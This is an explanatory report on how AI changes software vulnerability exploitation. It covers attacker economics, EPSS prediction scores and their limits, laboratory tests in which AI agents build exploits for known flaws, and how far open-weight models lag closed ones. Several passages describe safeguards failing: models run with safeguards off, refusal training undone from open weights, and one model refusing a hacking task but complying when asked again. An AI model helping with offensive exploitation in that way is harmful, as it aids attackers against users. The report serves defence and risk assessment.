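Published exploit code is a closer comparison because it saves attackers much of the writing, but most of the evidence concerns timing. Cyentia Institute's *Prioritization to Prediction, Vol. 7*, which covers CVEs published from 2017 to 2020, found that attacks began an average of 98 days earlier when exploit code came out before the patch. The previous volume, based on a different set of CVEs, found a difference of 47 days. The code is not necessarily the cause, since serious flaws may attract researchers and attackers at the same time. An earlier attack is also not always an additional one,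 because attackers might have used the same flaw a few months later.

Condon and colleagues found that, of all the CVEs with 2025 identifiers, 26% had public code or exploit details and 1.05% had been exploited by the end of the year. Attackers had therefore used at most about 4% of the flaws with public code or details. Even allowing for code that did not work and for later attacks, the gap is too wide for a shortage of exploits to be the main reason attackers leave flaws alone.

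### Would cheap exploits open up small targets?

The strongest case for a large rise in the share of vulnerabilities that attackers use starts from the same economics. In *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits*, Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025) describe the value of an attack as the profit per victim times the number of victims, minus the cost of finding the flaw and building the exploit. An exploit for a program with 10,000 users is cheaper to build than one for a program with 10 million, but not a thousand times cheaper. Attackers therefore concentrate on popular software, even though programs with few users are less well protected. If AI makes exploits nearly free to build, those programs become worth attacking.

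*To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) makes the same argument about small and poorly maintained software, and *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) extends it to organisations that were previously not worth an attacker's time.

At Herley's prices, an infected home computer is worth about 15 cents. If an exploit cost $20,000, attackers would have to infect about 133,000 home computers to break even. If it cost $200, they would need only about 1,300 and could make money from many more programs. For software that companies use, one large ransom could pay for even the $20,000 exploit, so the price was probably never the main obstacle.

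But a free exploit doesn't help an attacker if finding and extorting a small business costs more than the business would pay. Supporters of the long-tail argument reply that AI cuts these costs too. Carlini and colleagues tested this on half a million emails from the bankrupt energy company Enron. An AI model found more than 600 passwords, and over 95% of what it flagged was correct. A conventional tool found about 300, with just under 70% correct. The AI cost $60 to $100 to run and the conventional tool $1.50, so the AI was worth using if a password would sell for more than about 40 cents. *Ransomware 3.0* describes a prototype that ran an entire extortion attack for about $0.70 in AI fees.

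Carlini and colleagues assumed that AI models could exploit only simple flaws. That was reasonable in May 2025, but newer models are far more capable, which strengthens their argument. Even so, a prototype that is cheap to run may not make money, because someone still has to negotiate with victims, collect payment and avoid arrest. A gang that can handle only a limited number of victims will prefer the rich ones. AI would have to do most of that work cheaply before thousands of small victims became more attractive than one large company.

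Verizon found little sign in its data that attackers were moving to unusual targets. It describes AI as mainly scaling up known techniques and "not yet unlocking these novel or rare attack surfaces" (quoted in Devdiscourse's *AI-related data breaches surpass stolen credentials in cyber incidents, Verizon report says*). But according to Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026), the incidents took place between November 2024 and October 2025. That was before the most capable models existed, so the data can't show what attackers do with them.

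Attackers already exploit part of the long tail. Most of the exploited CVEs in Mosk's data came from vendors outside the large technology firms and China. Even a small vendor can have many users. A website add-on written by one person may run on thousands of sites that attackers can find and infect automatically over the internet. AI-written exploits are most likely to raise the exploited share for software like this, where an exploit may be the only thing attackers lack. They would raise it much less for a program that a few dozen firms run on their internal networks.

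Attacks on small targets and obscure software could grow considerably while the recorded share of CVEs that attackers exploit hardly moves. Carlini and colleagues expect attackers to use AI to find flaws as well as exploit them, and a flaw that only an attacker knows about has no CVE number. Even if the flaw is public, a small business may never find out how an intruder got in, so the exploit might go unrecorded.

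## How do exploit prediction models work, and can they foresee a change caused by AI?

Much of what makes a vulnerability attractive to attackers is public before anyone attacks it, including which product has the flaw, what kind of flaw it is, whether exploit code exists and how much people are discussing it. Exploit prediction models use this information to estimate the probability of an attack. If AI raises the share of vulnerabilities that attackers use, such a model might show the rise before catalogues of exploited vulnerabilities do, but only if the signs that preceded past attacks also precede the new ones.

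The best-known model is EPSS, whose daily scores estimate how likely someone is to try to exploit a CVE in the next 30 days. FIRST, an international association of incident response teams, publishes the scores for free. In *Predict, Don't Enumerate*, Roytman, who helped create EPSS and is an executive at Empirical Security, counts more than 120 security vendors that build the scores into their products.

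### From sensor records to a daily score

The original EPSS was a formula with 16 inputs that people could run in a spreadsheet. It estimated the chance that a vulnerability would be exploited within a year of disclosure. Version 2, released in 2022, estimated the chance of exploitation in the next 30 days instead, because security teams usually plan their patching about a month ahead. It also replaced the formula with a machine learning model that used more than 1,000 inputs. *Enhancing Vulnerability Prioritization* gives a detailed explanation of the method for version 3, which came out in March 2023.

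The model learns from known outcomes, called labels. Four organisations (Fortinet, AlienVault, GreyNoise and the Shadowserver Foundation) told the developers which CVEs their sensors had detected attackers trying to exploit each day. The developers merged these records into a yes or no for each CVE on each day. CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates vulnerability reports, objected to an earlier version partly because a probability needs a correctly specified event and time frame. In version 3, the event is any attempt that a sensor recognises, whether or not it succeeds, even on a machine without the flaw.

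The developers then collected 1,477 inputs for each CVE.

| Type of input | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor | 1,096 | Microsoft |
| Type of weakness | 188 | Buffer overflow |
| Wording of the description | 147 | "remote attacker" |
| References in the CVE entry | 17 | Number of links to patches |
| Components of the severity score | 15 | Whether an attacker needs an account |
| Hacking tools and scanners | 4 | Whether a free scanner can detect the flaw |
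| Published exploit code | 3 | Code on GitHub or in Metasploit |
| Expert lists | 3 | Presence in CISA's catalogue |
| Posts on Twitter | 3 | Mentions in the last seven days |
| Age | 1 | Days since publication |

Version 3 turns these inputs into a score with boosted decision trees. A decision tree groups vulnerabilities by a series of questions, such as whether exploit code exists and whether the flaw can be exploited remotely, and gives each group a score. A single tree makes many mistakes, so training adds trees one at a time, each correcting part of the remaining error. For example, an early tree might give every flaw with public exploit code the same score. If attackers mostly use the flaws in popular products, a later tree raises the score for those and lowers it for the others. Version 3 adds up the scores from 65 trees. The developers also tried a transformer, the type of neural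 network behind modern chatbots, and it did slightly worse.

The final test used a model trained on data from November 2021 to October 2022. The model scored every CVE as it stood on 1 December 2022, and the test compared those scores with the attacks that sensors recorded over the next 30 days. In that time, sensors recorded attacks on almost 8,000 of the 192,035 CVEs, about 4%.

The scores are useful as probabilities only if they are calibrated, meaning that about one in ten CVEs with a score of 10% should see an attack within 30 days. The developers grouped CVEs by score and found that predicted and actual rates matched closely. They also calculated the Brier score, the average squared difference between the probability and the outcome, with an attack counting as 1 and no attack as 0. Version 3 had a Brier score of 0.0162, where 0 is perfect. Giving every CVE the average probability of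 4% would have resulted in a Brier score of about 0.04.

### What the accuracy figures mean

Two measures describe how well a model picks out the vulnerabilities that attackers will use. Precision is the fraction of flagged vulnerabilities that attackers go on to use. Recall is the fraction of the vulnerabilities attackers use that the model had flagged.

Suppose a company has 1,000 vulnerabilities and attackers will try to exploit 40 of them in the next month. The company fixes the 35 with the highest scores, including 27 of those 40. Precision is 27 out of 35, or 77%, and recall is 27 out of 40, or 68%. Version 3 had about the same precision and recall in its test when the developers flagged every CVE with a score of at least 0.36.

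The company could instead fix every flaw with a severity score of 7 or more. At the rates from the same test, it would fix 581 flaws to catch 33 of the 40, a precision below 6%. With EPSS, it could catch 33 by fixing 73.

Flagging more vulnerabilities generally raises recall and lowers precision. Researchers compare models without choosing a threshold by calculating the area under the precision-recall curve, which is roughly the average precision across all levels of recall. For example, if attackers use two of ten vulnerabilities and a model ranks those two first and fourth, precision is 1 out of 1 when the list reaches the first and 2 out of 4 when it reaches the second, so the average is 0.75. A perfect ranking scores 1, and random guessing scores about the share of vulnerabilities that attackers use.

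By this measure, EPSS improved from 0.30 in version 1 to 0.43 in version 2 and 0.78 in version 3. Version 4 followed in March 2025 and version 5 on 15 June 2026. Empirical Security tested both on data from 4 May 2026. Version 4 scored 0.514 and version 5 scored 0.633, while guessing would have scored about 0.025. The company attributes the improvement to better training methods, better calibration and a better classifier for published exploit code.

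Version 3's 0.78 and version 5's 0.633 come from different tests, so the drop does not mean that the model got worse. The model now has to predict attacks detected by more kinds of sensor. According to Empirical Security's *Introducing EPSS v4*, version 4 added malware activity and detections on individual computers. Attacked CVEs also made up only about 2.5% of the total in the 2026 test, instead of 4%, which makes them harder to find.

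A model can get better at ranking vulnerabilities without getting better at forecasting how many of them attackers will use. A model that gave every CVE a probability of 2.5% would be useless for deciding what to patch, yet it would get the total right in a month when attackers tried 2.5% of CVEs. Forecasting the exploited share depends on calibration, and the 23% improvement from version 4 to version 5 was in ranking.

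### Adding up the scores

If the scores are calibrated, their sum is the expected number of CVEs that attackers will try to exploit, even when every score is low.

| Group | CVEs | Probability for each | Expected number attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low scores | 5,000 | 0.2% | 10 |
| Medium scores | 400 | 5% | 20 |
| High scores | 100 | 40% | 40 |
| All | 5,500 | | 70 |

The forecast is 70 attacked CVEs, or about 1.3%. Ten of them come from the low-scoring group, although nobody can tell in advance which ten. Jay Jacobs, the lead developer of EPSS, likewise says in runZero's *Predicting exploitation* that even a small probability matters across a very large number of vulnerabilities.

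The actual number will differ from 70 by chance. If attacks on different CVEs were independent, it would usually fall between about 55 and 85. Real attacks are not independent, because one criminal campaign may try several flaws in the same product. The expected total is still 70, but very low and very high totals are more likely.

The sum of the scores for all 318,000 CVEs mostly reflects old flaws that attackers use month after month, so a forecaster who wants the exploited share of new vulnerabilities should add only the scores of new ones. Adding together the sums from successive months would also overcount, because a flaw that attackers use every month for a year would count twelve times.

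### NIST's estimate of past exploitation

The US standards institute NIST published a formula in 2025 that is meant to solve this problem. Mell and Spring (2025), in *Likely Exploited Vulnerabilities*, combine a CVE's past EPSS scores into the probability that someone has ever exploited it. They take one score every 30 days and call them p₁, p₂ and so on. The chance that nobody attacked in the first 30 days is 1 − p₁, and multiplying these chances gives the probability that nobody ever attacked. Subtracting the result from 1 gives the answer:

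LEV ≥ 1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₙ)

If the last period is shorter than 30 days, the formula reduces its score in proportion.

Mell and Spring show this for CVE-2023-1730, a flaw in a WordPress add-on for handling support requests. It received 20 scores between May 2023 and November 2024. The first three were zero, and most of the others were about 0.05. The three highest were 0.10, 0.13 and 0.16, so the chance of no attack in any of those three periods was 0.90 × 0.87 × 0.84, or 66%. Over all 20 periods, that chance falls to 30%, so the formula gives a 70% probability that someone has exploited the flaw, although no single score was above 0.16.

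Adding these probabilities for many CVEs gives an estimate of how many were exploited. For the 66,125 CVEs published between March 2023, when version 3 came out, and January 2025, the estimate is 1,006, or 1.5%. Including CVEs scored by earlier, less accurate versions raises the share to 4.7% and then to 8.7%. For all 273,979 CVEs, the share is 14.6%.

Mell and Spring argue that these figures are minimums because EPSS scores assume no earlier attack, and an earlier attack makes another more likely. But EPSS predicts attempts that its sensors record, and 14.6% is too high to be a minimum for those. Cyentia Institute found that the sensors had recorded attempts on 13,807 CVEs in total by May 2024. The formula's figure for January 2025 is 39,925, nearly three times as many.

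Poor early scores probably explain part of the excess. The formula also treats each month as independent, but attackers tend to keep using the same flaws. Suppose 20 similar CVEs each have a score of 5% for 20 months. If attackers use the same one every month and none of the others, the scores are perfectly calibrated and attackers have exploited only one CVE. The formula gives each CVE a probability of 64%, which implies that attackers have exploited about 13. Mell and Spring list poor calibration and dependence between scores among the possible sources of error, and say the size of the error is unknown. NIST was looking for companies with suitable data to test the formula.

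The formula is more useful for finding gaps in the catalogues. Several hundred CVEs have a probability close to 1, and many of them are missing from the lists that Mell and Spring checked. But even a 10% threshold captures less than 60% of CISA's catalogue.

### From the whole internet to one organisation

EPSS predicts attacks anywhere, not attacks on a particular company. Shaffer and Voicu (2026), in *Modeling Local Exploit Hazard*, adjust the scores for an organisation's own defences. They use Bayesian statistics, starting with an estimate and updating it as evidence comes in.

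The first step is to estimate how often a defence, such as a firewall, stops an attack. Before any evidence is added, the model treats every success rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely. Experts' opinions and test results then narrow this range. If an organisation uses no expert opinions and its firewall blocks 14 of 20 simulated attacks, the average estimate becomes 15 out of 22, or 68%. A flaw with an EPSS score of 10% then has a local probability of about 3.2%.

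The model next converts this 30-day probability into a daily rate, called a hazard, so it can calculate the probability over any length of time. If the daily rate stayed constant, the 3.2% probability over 30 days would become about 33% over a year. But attacks usually become less likely as a flaw ages. Shaffer and Voicu estimated this decline from the delay between publication and entry into CISA's catalogue for 1,362 CVEs. With their estimate, a newly published flaw has about a 14% chance of local exploitation within a year.

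Cheap AI-written exploits could change this estimated decline by letting attackers move faster, which would put more of the risk in the first days and less in later months. The model would be slow to reflect this change, because its estimate leaves out flaws that entered the catalogue on or before the day of publication, and CISA often lists a flaw long after the first attack. An organisation could get earlier evidence by simulating attacks with current AI tools, because its estimated risk would rise immediately if its defences blocked fewer attacks.

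Combining risks within one organisation also requires more care than combining them for the whole CVE list. Shaffer and Voicu give the example of 15 flaws in the same web framework, each with a 2% probability of being exploited. If the flaws are independent, there is a 26% chance that attackers will exploit at least one. If attackers will exploit either all of them or none, the chance is only 2%.

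### What happens when attackers change

EPSS can respond quickly to some changes. Its inputs update every day, so a vulnerability's score rises when someone publishes exploit code for it, when a scanner adds it or when many people write about it. If AI leads to more new vulnerabilities of the kind that attackers already target, the sum of the scores rises as it should. The scores become less reliable when the relationship between the inputs and the attacks changes, because the model learned that relationship from past attackers.

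Exploit code is the most important example, since in version 3 it influenced scores more than any other group of inputs. EPSS checks whether the code exists but not whether it works (Shaikh 2026, *FORGE*). That was a reasonable shortcut when writing an exploit took an expert's time, because it showed that someone thought the flaw was worth the effort. An exploit that costs a few dollars to write is much weaker evidence of that interest.

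As an example of what could go wrong, suppose attackers use 20 of 1,000 CVEs. AI then writes exploits for a randomly chosen half of the CVEs that have none, and attackers don't change their behaviour.

| | With public exploit code | Without |
|---|---|---|
| CVEs before | 50 | 950 |
| Attacked | 10 (20%) | 10 (about 1%) |
| CVEs after | 525 | 475 |
| Attacked | 15 (about 3%) | 5 (about 1%) |

A model trained on the earlier data would give each of the 525 CVEs a probability of 20%. It would forecast about 110 attacked CVEs, although the true number is still 20. Someone who watched only the sum of the scores would conclude that AI had caused a large increase in attacks. The real EPSS uses many other inputs, which would reduce the error, and version 5's improved classifier for exploit code may help separate promising code from junk.

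The model could also make the opposite error and give low scores to vulnerabilities that attackers are exploiting. Attackers who use AI to write their own exploits have no reason to publish them. The vulnerabilities they target might have no public exploit code and few mentions, and might be in software from a small vendor that attackers used to ignore. These vulnerabilities would keep low scores until the sensors recorded attacks and the developers retrained the model.

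In Shaikh's test, AI agents built small applications around 603 known vulnerabilities and then attacked them. They triggered the flaw in about 68% of cases, whether its EPSS score was high or low. The agents had designed the applications to be exploitable, so the same attacks might not work on real systems. But the result suggests that flaws with high scores are no longer technically easier to exploit than the rest, and that the remaining difference is mainly whether attackers want to use them.

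Retraining corrects these errors only after the new attacks have appeared in the data. Most of the sensors that supply the labels recognise an attack by its signature, which someone has to write first. Each training example then needs 30 days of observation. Version 3 also learned from a full year of records, so if attacks on some type of flaw doubled in the last month and the model gave every month equal weight, the average rate for that type would rise by only about 8%.

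Retraining can also hide the change. According to Empirical Security, version 3 became slightly less accurate over two years until version 4 replaced it. The loss of accuracy was a sign that attackers or the data had changed, and the new model removed that sign. Scores also shift between versions. Empirical Security's *EPSS*, a post that compares thresholds, found that versions 3 and 4 cross over at a probability of about 2.5%, so the same score does not select the same fraction of vulnerabilities in both. A jump in the average score in June 2026, when version 5 came out, would not be evidence about attackers.

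New data sources have the same effect. Sensors recorded activity on almost 8,000 CVEs in December 2022 and on about 12,000 a month by the release of version 4, which had just added new kinds of detection. To detect a change caused by AI, a forecaster would need to keep an old version running with unchanged data sources and compare its predicted totals with the observed ones.

Public attention might offer a faster signal than recorded attacks. In *Modeling Sparse and Bursty Vulnerability Sightings* (2025), Bonhomme and Dulaunoy of CIRCL, Luxembourg's computer incident response centre, tried to forecast "sightings" of individual CVEs. Sightings include published exploit code, scanner templates, social media posts and sensor detections.

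SARIMAX, a standard time-series method, failed. It needs about 50 to 100 observations, but a new vulnerability has only 10 to 30 days of data, often mostly zeros with a few sudden peaks. Some of its forecasts were negative, and its uncertainty ranges were too wide to be useful. Poisson regression, which is designed for counts of events, gave more sensible results. Simple curves did too, with an S-shaped curve used while interest is growing and a falling one after the peak.

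These methods describe how attention to a flaw rises and fades after the first sightings. One forecast that used data up to 1 November 2025 overestimated later sightings because the model missed the start of the decline. The method also counts every sighting equally, whether it is a post about the flaw or an attack. A large increase in AI-written exploit code would therefore produce many more sightings even if nobody used the code.

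### The dispute over EPSS in 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic published a guide for security teams that expect AI to find many more flaws. Anthropic advised them to patch everything in CISA's catalogue first, then every CVE above an EPSS threshold of their choice. CSO Online (2026) reported that the advice attracted attention because Anthropic's new model, Mythos, was one reason to expect the increase. Roytman thinks this was the first time a leading AI company had publicly recommended a specialised prediction model for defence. He also reports that Anthropic told teams to plan for about ten times as many findings over two years.

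The main argument for EPSS is that it reduces workload. In Empirical Security's test of version 4, a team that fixed every CVE with a severity score of 7 or more would have fixed about half of all CVEs and covered 75% of the ones attacked in the next 30 days. With EPSS, it could have covered about the same share by fixing 6% of all CVEs. The amount of work saved grows as AI finds more flaws.

Some security leaders consider EPSS obsolete because it relies on data that lags behind attacks, according to daily.dev's *Anthropic bets on EPSS for the coming bug surge*, which summarises the CSO Online article. The security company Qualys studied more than 10,000 organisations over four years and found that the average time to exploitation had fallen to minus one day, meaning that the first attack came, on average, a day before disclosure, according to IT Brief New Zealand's *Qualys warns attackers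 exploit flaws before disclosure* (2026). ThreatCluster's summary of the CSO Online article mentions a projected time to exploitation of one hour for 2026.

These averages are weaker evidence against EPSS than they look. A few zero-days that attackers used for months before disclosure can pull the average below zero even if most attacks come much later. In the Cyentia data, 60% of exploited CVEs saw their first recorded attack more than a month after publication, and EPSS can help with those. That data ends in 2024, however, and AI may have shortened the delay since. EPSS gives no score to a flaw that attackers use before it has a CVE number, and its score may come too late for one they use within hours of publication.

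Another criticism, from the security research blog SCADA StrangeLove (2025), is that EPSS scores work well for mass exploitation but badly for quiet attacks on chosen targets. Its example is MongoBleed, a flaw in the database software MongoDB, which had a score close to zero although CISA had confirmed that attackers were using it. The blog also found that a threshold of 10% misses half of CISA's catalogue, while a threshold of 0.1% would mean patching nearly a quarter of the year's CVEs. Shaikh cites two other studies that found flaws had low scores when they entered the catalogue.

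If the model is calibrated, attackers should exploit a few of the many flaws with low scores, so one such case is not a mistake. The figure for half of CISA's catalogue is more serious, though it fits the way the developers trained the model. In December 2022 the catalogue contained only 5.9% of the CVEs that the sensors had detected attackers trying to exploit, so a model can predict sensor activity well and still miss many of the flaws that CISA lists. Anthropic's advice to start with the catalogue covers part of this gap, but only once someone has discovered the attack.

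The makers of EPSS accept that the scores are not enough. Empirical Security's *Anthropic Is Right About EPSS. That Still Leaves the Hard Part* agrees with the guide but stresses that a global model lacks information about which systems a company runs, how exposed they are or what protects them. Empirical Security sells local models that include this information, so it has a commercial interest in the argument.

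Some evidence from 2026 suggests that EPSS has kept up with attackers so far. According to a summary in Empirical Security's *Research* index, the number of disclosed vulnerabilities more than tripled during the year (another post there says it doubled), but the number of exploited ones did not grow as fast. Exploited vulnerabilities were also easier to spot than the growth in disclosures would suggest, according to the same summary. But Empirical Security maintains EPSS, and its sensors are least likely to detect the targeted attacks that worry the critics.

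## How many known vulnerabilities can AI turn into working exploits?

In tests published up to November 2026, AI systems produced working exploits for roughly 40% to 70% of the vulnerabilities they attempted. The cost ranged from a few dollars for a flaw in a small web package to about $1,000 for an attack on a browser or an operating system. The definition of "working" differed from test to test, and the researchers usually chose the flaws and prepared the target.

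### Hundreds of flaws for a few dollars each

Early results depended heavily on the sample. In 2024, agents built on OpenAI's GPT-4 exploited 87% of 15 disclosed flaws when researchers gave them the descriptions. (An agent is an AI model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a command line.) Shaikh recounts another early test, in which the best agents exploited 13% of 40 critical flaws in web applications.

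Two later systems tried hundreds of CVEs. CVE-GENIE, which Ullah and colleagues presented in 2025, covered 841 CVEs in 22 programming languages. It rebuilt the original vulnerable program on a virtual machine and attacked it there. To count as a success, the exploit had to capture a hidden marker that proved the attack had worked. CVE-GENIE succeeded on 51% of the CVEs. Many of the failures had little to do with exploitation. In 110 cases the system could not set up the software, and in 198 it reached a time or cost limit.

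Shaikh tested FORGE on 603 CVEs, all from CVE-GENIE's list. FORGE attacked small purpose-built applications instead of the original programs, and its 68% success rate counts three quite different outcomes as successes.

| Outcome | What happened | CVEs | Share of the 603 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No test application | FORGE could not build or start one | 179 | 30% |
| No evidence | The attack had no visible effect on the flaw | 15 | 2% |
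| Triggered | The attack set off the flaw | 81 | 13% |
| Exploited | The attack did real damage, such as stealing data | 295 | 49% |
| Compromised | The attack took full control or copied all the data | 33 | 5% |

Counting only attacks that did real damage lowers the rate from 68% to 54%, and counting only full compromises lowers it to about 5%. The last figure is somewhat low because some types of flaw can never give an attacker full control. FORGE gained full control of 10.5% of the applications where that was possible. A second AI model graded the attempts, and when Shaikh checked 91 of the grades, the evidence fully supported 92% of them.

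The two systems often failed on different flaws. CVE-GENIE had failed on 287 of the CVEs in FORGE's sample, and FORGE triggered 182 of those. At least one of the systems got a result on 498 of the 603 CVEs (83%), which suggests that many failures came from the test set-up rather than the flaws.

Neither result is much evidence about the software that attackers value most. The CVEs came from open-source web projects and libraries, and Shaikh left out 37 flaws that corrupt a program's memory. Such flaws are common in browsers and operating systems, which also have several layers of protection.

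### Browsers and operating systems

Anthropic's *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* tested whether Claude Mythos Preview could build exploits for known vulnerabilities, starting from fixes that software makers had already released. From 18 recent Firefox patches, the model built eight exploits that ran an attacker's code. From 21 patches to the Windows kernel (the core of the operating system), it built eight complete attacks that gave an ordinary user full control of the machine, although Microsoft does not publish the kernel's source code. With their safeguards turned off, Anthropic's public models could also build exploits, but fewer.

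The success rates were 44% for Firefox and 38% for Windows, but these figures are rough because the samples were small. The eight successes in 18 attempts for Firefox are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about a quarter to two thirds.

OpenAI ran a much larger test on the Linux kernel. *A thousand fewer paths to root*, which OpenAI published on 4 November 2026, states that the system validated 948 vulnerabilities and generated patches for them. Some news reports described the 948 as exploits and others as fixes, but the number counts vulnerabilities, each with a working exploit and a draft patch. According to Leong (2026), in *OpenAI Just Found Nearly 1,000 Ways To Gain Root Access In Linux*, the patches were candidates for people to review.

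The system confirmed 1,724 flaws by reproducing them on isolated virtual machines, then exploited 55% of them. It used GPT-6 Cyber, which OpenAI trained to find and validate exploitable flaws within limits that researchers set, according to OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber*. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, produced 166 exploits with the same supporting software, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026).

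The system found these flaws itself by searching the kernel's code, so they were not published CVEs, and the 55% is a rate for flaws that AI has already found and confirmed. The jump from 166 to 948 also reflects both finding and exploiting flaws, since a model that finds more flaws has more to exploit. ExploitGym, a test that researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, created with OpenAI and other AI companies, measures exploitation separately by telling the model which flaw to exploit. GPT-6 Cyber succeeded in 48.5% of the tasks and GPT-5.6 Cyber in 32.1%.

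All 948 Linux flaws are "local privilege escalation" flaws, which let someone who can already run programs on a computer take it over completely. Such a flaw is valuable to attackers after they break in, but it would not by itself get them into new victims' computers.

### Attacking users before the fix arrives

The most realistic test of this kind came from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) summarises the experiment, which looked at the patch gap, the time between a fix becoming public and its release to users. Firefox is open source, so anyone can read a fix in its code before Mozilla ships the version that contains it. The researchers used GLM 5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai that anyone can download and run, and gave it only information that was public when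 each version of Firefox came out.

To succeed, an exploit had to read a file from a visitor's computer and send it to the attacker when the visitor only opened a web page. GLM 5.3 succeeded on all six versions that Mozilla released between 17 September and 26 October 2026. It had up to 48 hours for each, and its fastest attempt took 12 hours. The RAND study of human exploit writers found a median time of 22 days, though for different targets.

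The attacks on the most recent versions also needed a second, unpublished flaw, so they were part n-day and part zero-day. Because they all relied on that flaw, they are weaker evidence than the same number of independent successes. Epoch AI reported the flaw to Mozilla, which fixed it in Firefox 159 on 27 October. The fix should make similar attacks harder.

The researchers spent around $100,000 on similar attacks against Google Chrome without success. They don't regard this as strong evidence that Chrome is safe, because better instructions or a stronger open-weight model might have worked. They mention Kimi K3.1 Pro, a Chinese model whose weights were due in early November.

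Firefox and Chrome now release updates every week, but updates to other software reach users far more slowly. In companies, a patch for the programs on employees' computers can take more than six months to reach 90% of machines, according to research cited in *SoK* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026). An attacker who builds an exploit in two days would have most of that time to use it.

Attacks in the patch gap could also increase the number of n-days that appear as zero-days in the statistics, because some of these attacks would happen before the CVE entry is published.

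### What an exploit costs

The prices in these tests cover different amounts of work.

| Test | Cost | What the money bought |
|---|---|---|
| FORGE, 603 CVEs | $1.50 per CVE | A test application, an attack on it and rules for detecting the attack |
| CVE-GENIE, 841 CVEs | $2.77 per CVE | A copy of the original program and an attempt to exploit it |
| Epoch AI, Firefox | About $1,000 per version | One successful attack, after more than $100,000 of preparation |
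| OpenAI, Linux kernel | About $1,280 per exploited flaw | A search for flaws, exploits and draft patches |
| Epoch AI, Chrome | About $100,000 in total | No successful attack |

The Linux figure comes from *AI Agents Got Root on Linux via 948 Kernel Flaws* (Kovacs, 2026) and is the total cost of $1.2 million divided by the 948 flaws. That total includes the cost of finding the flaws, so exploits for published kernel flaws should cost less. The OpenAI and Epoch AI figures include the charges for running the models but not the researchers' time.

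For simple web flaws, the cost hardly matters any more. FORGE's whole experiment cost about $900, or about $27 for each of the 33 full compromises. Shaikh estimates that running FORGE on every CVE published in a year would cost about $72,000, although it can't handle many of them.

Preparing the Firefox attacks cost about $100,000. Including that, the six successes cost about $17,000 each, but a seventh would have cost only about $1,000. At the old price of about 15 cents for an infected home computer, an attacker would need roughly 6,700 victims to recover $1,000 and about 670,000 to recover the preparation cost. Firefox has about 200 million users, so both are conceivable, but the attacker would have to get victims to open the page before they updated Firefox. The high preparation cost therefore favours a group that attacks version after version, or one that gets the preparation from somebody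 else.

Newer models also need less computing for the same result. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol performed about as well as Mythos Preview on another exploitation test, ExploitBench, while producing about a third as much text. Developers charge partly by the amount of text a model produces, so an attacker's bill can fall even if list prices stay the same.

### How long until attackers have the same models

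The strongest models in these tests are closed, meaning their developers run them, choose who gets access and can ban customers who misuse them. OpenAI at first released GPT-6 Cyber only to approved customers. Anthropic first gave Mythos Preview to a limited group through Project Glasswing, so that defenders could start work before similar models became widely available.

The developer of an open-weight model can't monitor people who run it on their own machines or withdraw the copies they have downloaded. Developers can train a model to refuse harmful requests, but users who have the weights can often undo that training. The lag between closed and open-weight models is therefore roughly the time defenders have before attackers can use a given ability without supervision.

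The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. One test consisted of 70 short tasks, ranging from beginner problems to ones for people with more than ten years of experience. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from June 2026, did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier. The other test was a simulated attack on a company network, with 32 steps and about 20 computers, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got about as far in this attack as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI considers this test weaker evidence because it has fewer simulated networks than short tasks.

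For most of 2025, AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months for open-weight models, so they have been catching up. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a similar figure of six to seven months for GLM 5.3, from an analysis Lee and Barry published on 16 October 2026.

If the lag stays between four and seven months, open-weight models would match Mythos Preview, announced in April 2026, between August and November 2026. They would match GPT-6 Cyber between March and June 2027. Epoch AI's estimate puts GLM 5.3, released in August, about level with the closed models of early 2026, which suggests that it had not caught up with Mythos Preview. AISI warns that its results don't predict whether open-weight models will repeat the unusually large jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April.

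Developers of open-weight models have tried to add safeguards, but these did not stop Epoch AI or AISI. Z.ai delayed releasing the weights of GLM 5.3 by two weeks to test and strengthen its controls, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Epoch AI described its work as a security exercise and met no refusals from Z.ai or any other company that ran the model for it. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a task from AISI but complied when asked again.

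Attackers who wait also pay less. On tasks that Claude Opus 4.6 and GLM-5.2 both always solved, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12. On tasks that Claude Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek V4-Pro both always solved, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and V4-Pro cost $0.28.

### Why a laboratory success rate is not an exploited share

Laboratory tests measure how often AI can exploit flaws that researchers selected, on targets they prepared. A 50% success rate in such a test therefore doesn't mean attackers will exploit close to 50% of published CVEs.

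FORGE and CVE-GENIE worked with open-source projects, where the AI can read the code and download the vulnerable version. Attackers also rely heavily on flaws in routers, firewalls and cameras, whose makers often keep the code secret. Tests on web packages don't show how well AI would do on those devices. It might do worse because they are hard to obtain and set up, or better because many have few protections.

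The test environment matters as much. Shaikh's applications show error messages that a careful developer would hide, contain data for the agent to steal, and have no login system, firewall or limit on repeated requests. Failed exploits can also be misleading, because the generated application may never have used the vulnerable part of the package.

Most tests also leave out the people and tools that defend real networks. AISI's simulated networks have no security staff, and models are not penalized for setting off alarms. OpenAI's Linux exploits had to get past the kernel's built-in protections, as Leong describes, but no security team was watching the machines.

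Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports results on real software and hardware with no planted flaws. GPT-6 Astra solved 63% of the easy challenges, 30% of the medium ones and 39% of the hard ones, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved between 14% and 17% in each of these groups. Neither model solved any of the most difficult "elite" challenges. Some of the challenges require finding a new flaw, which is harder than exploiting a published one. The results show rapid progress on real systems, but in late 2026 a leading model still failed against the best-defended ones.

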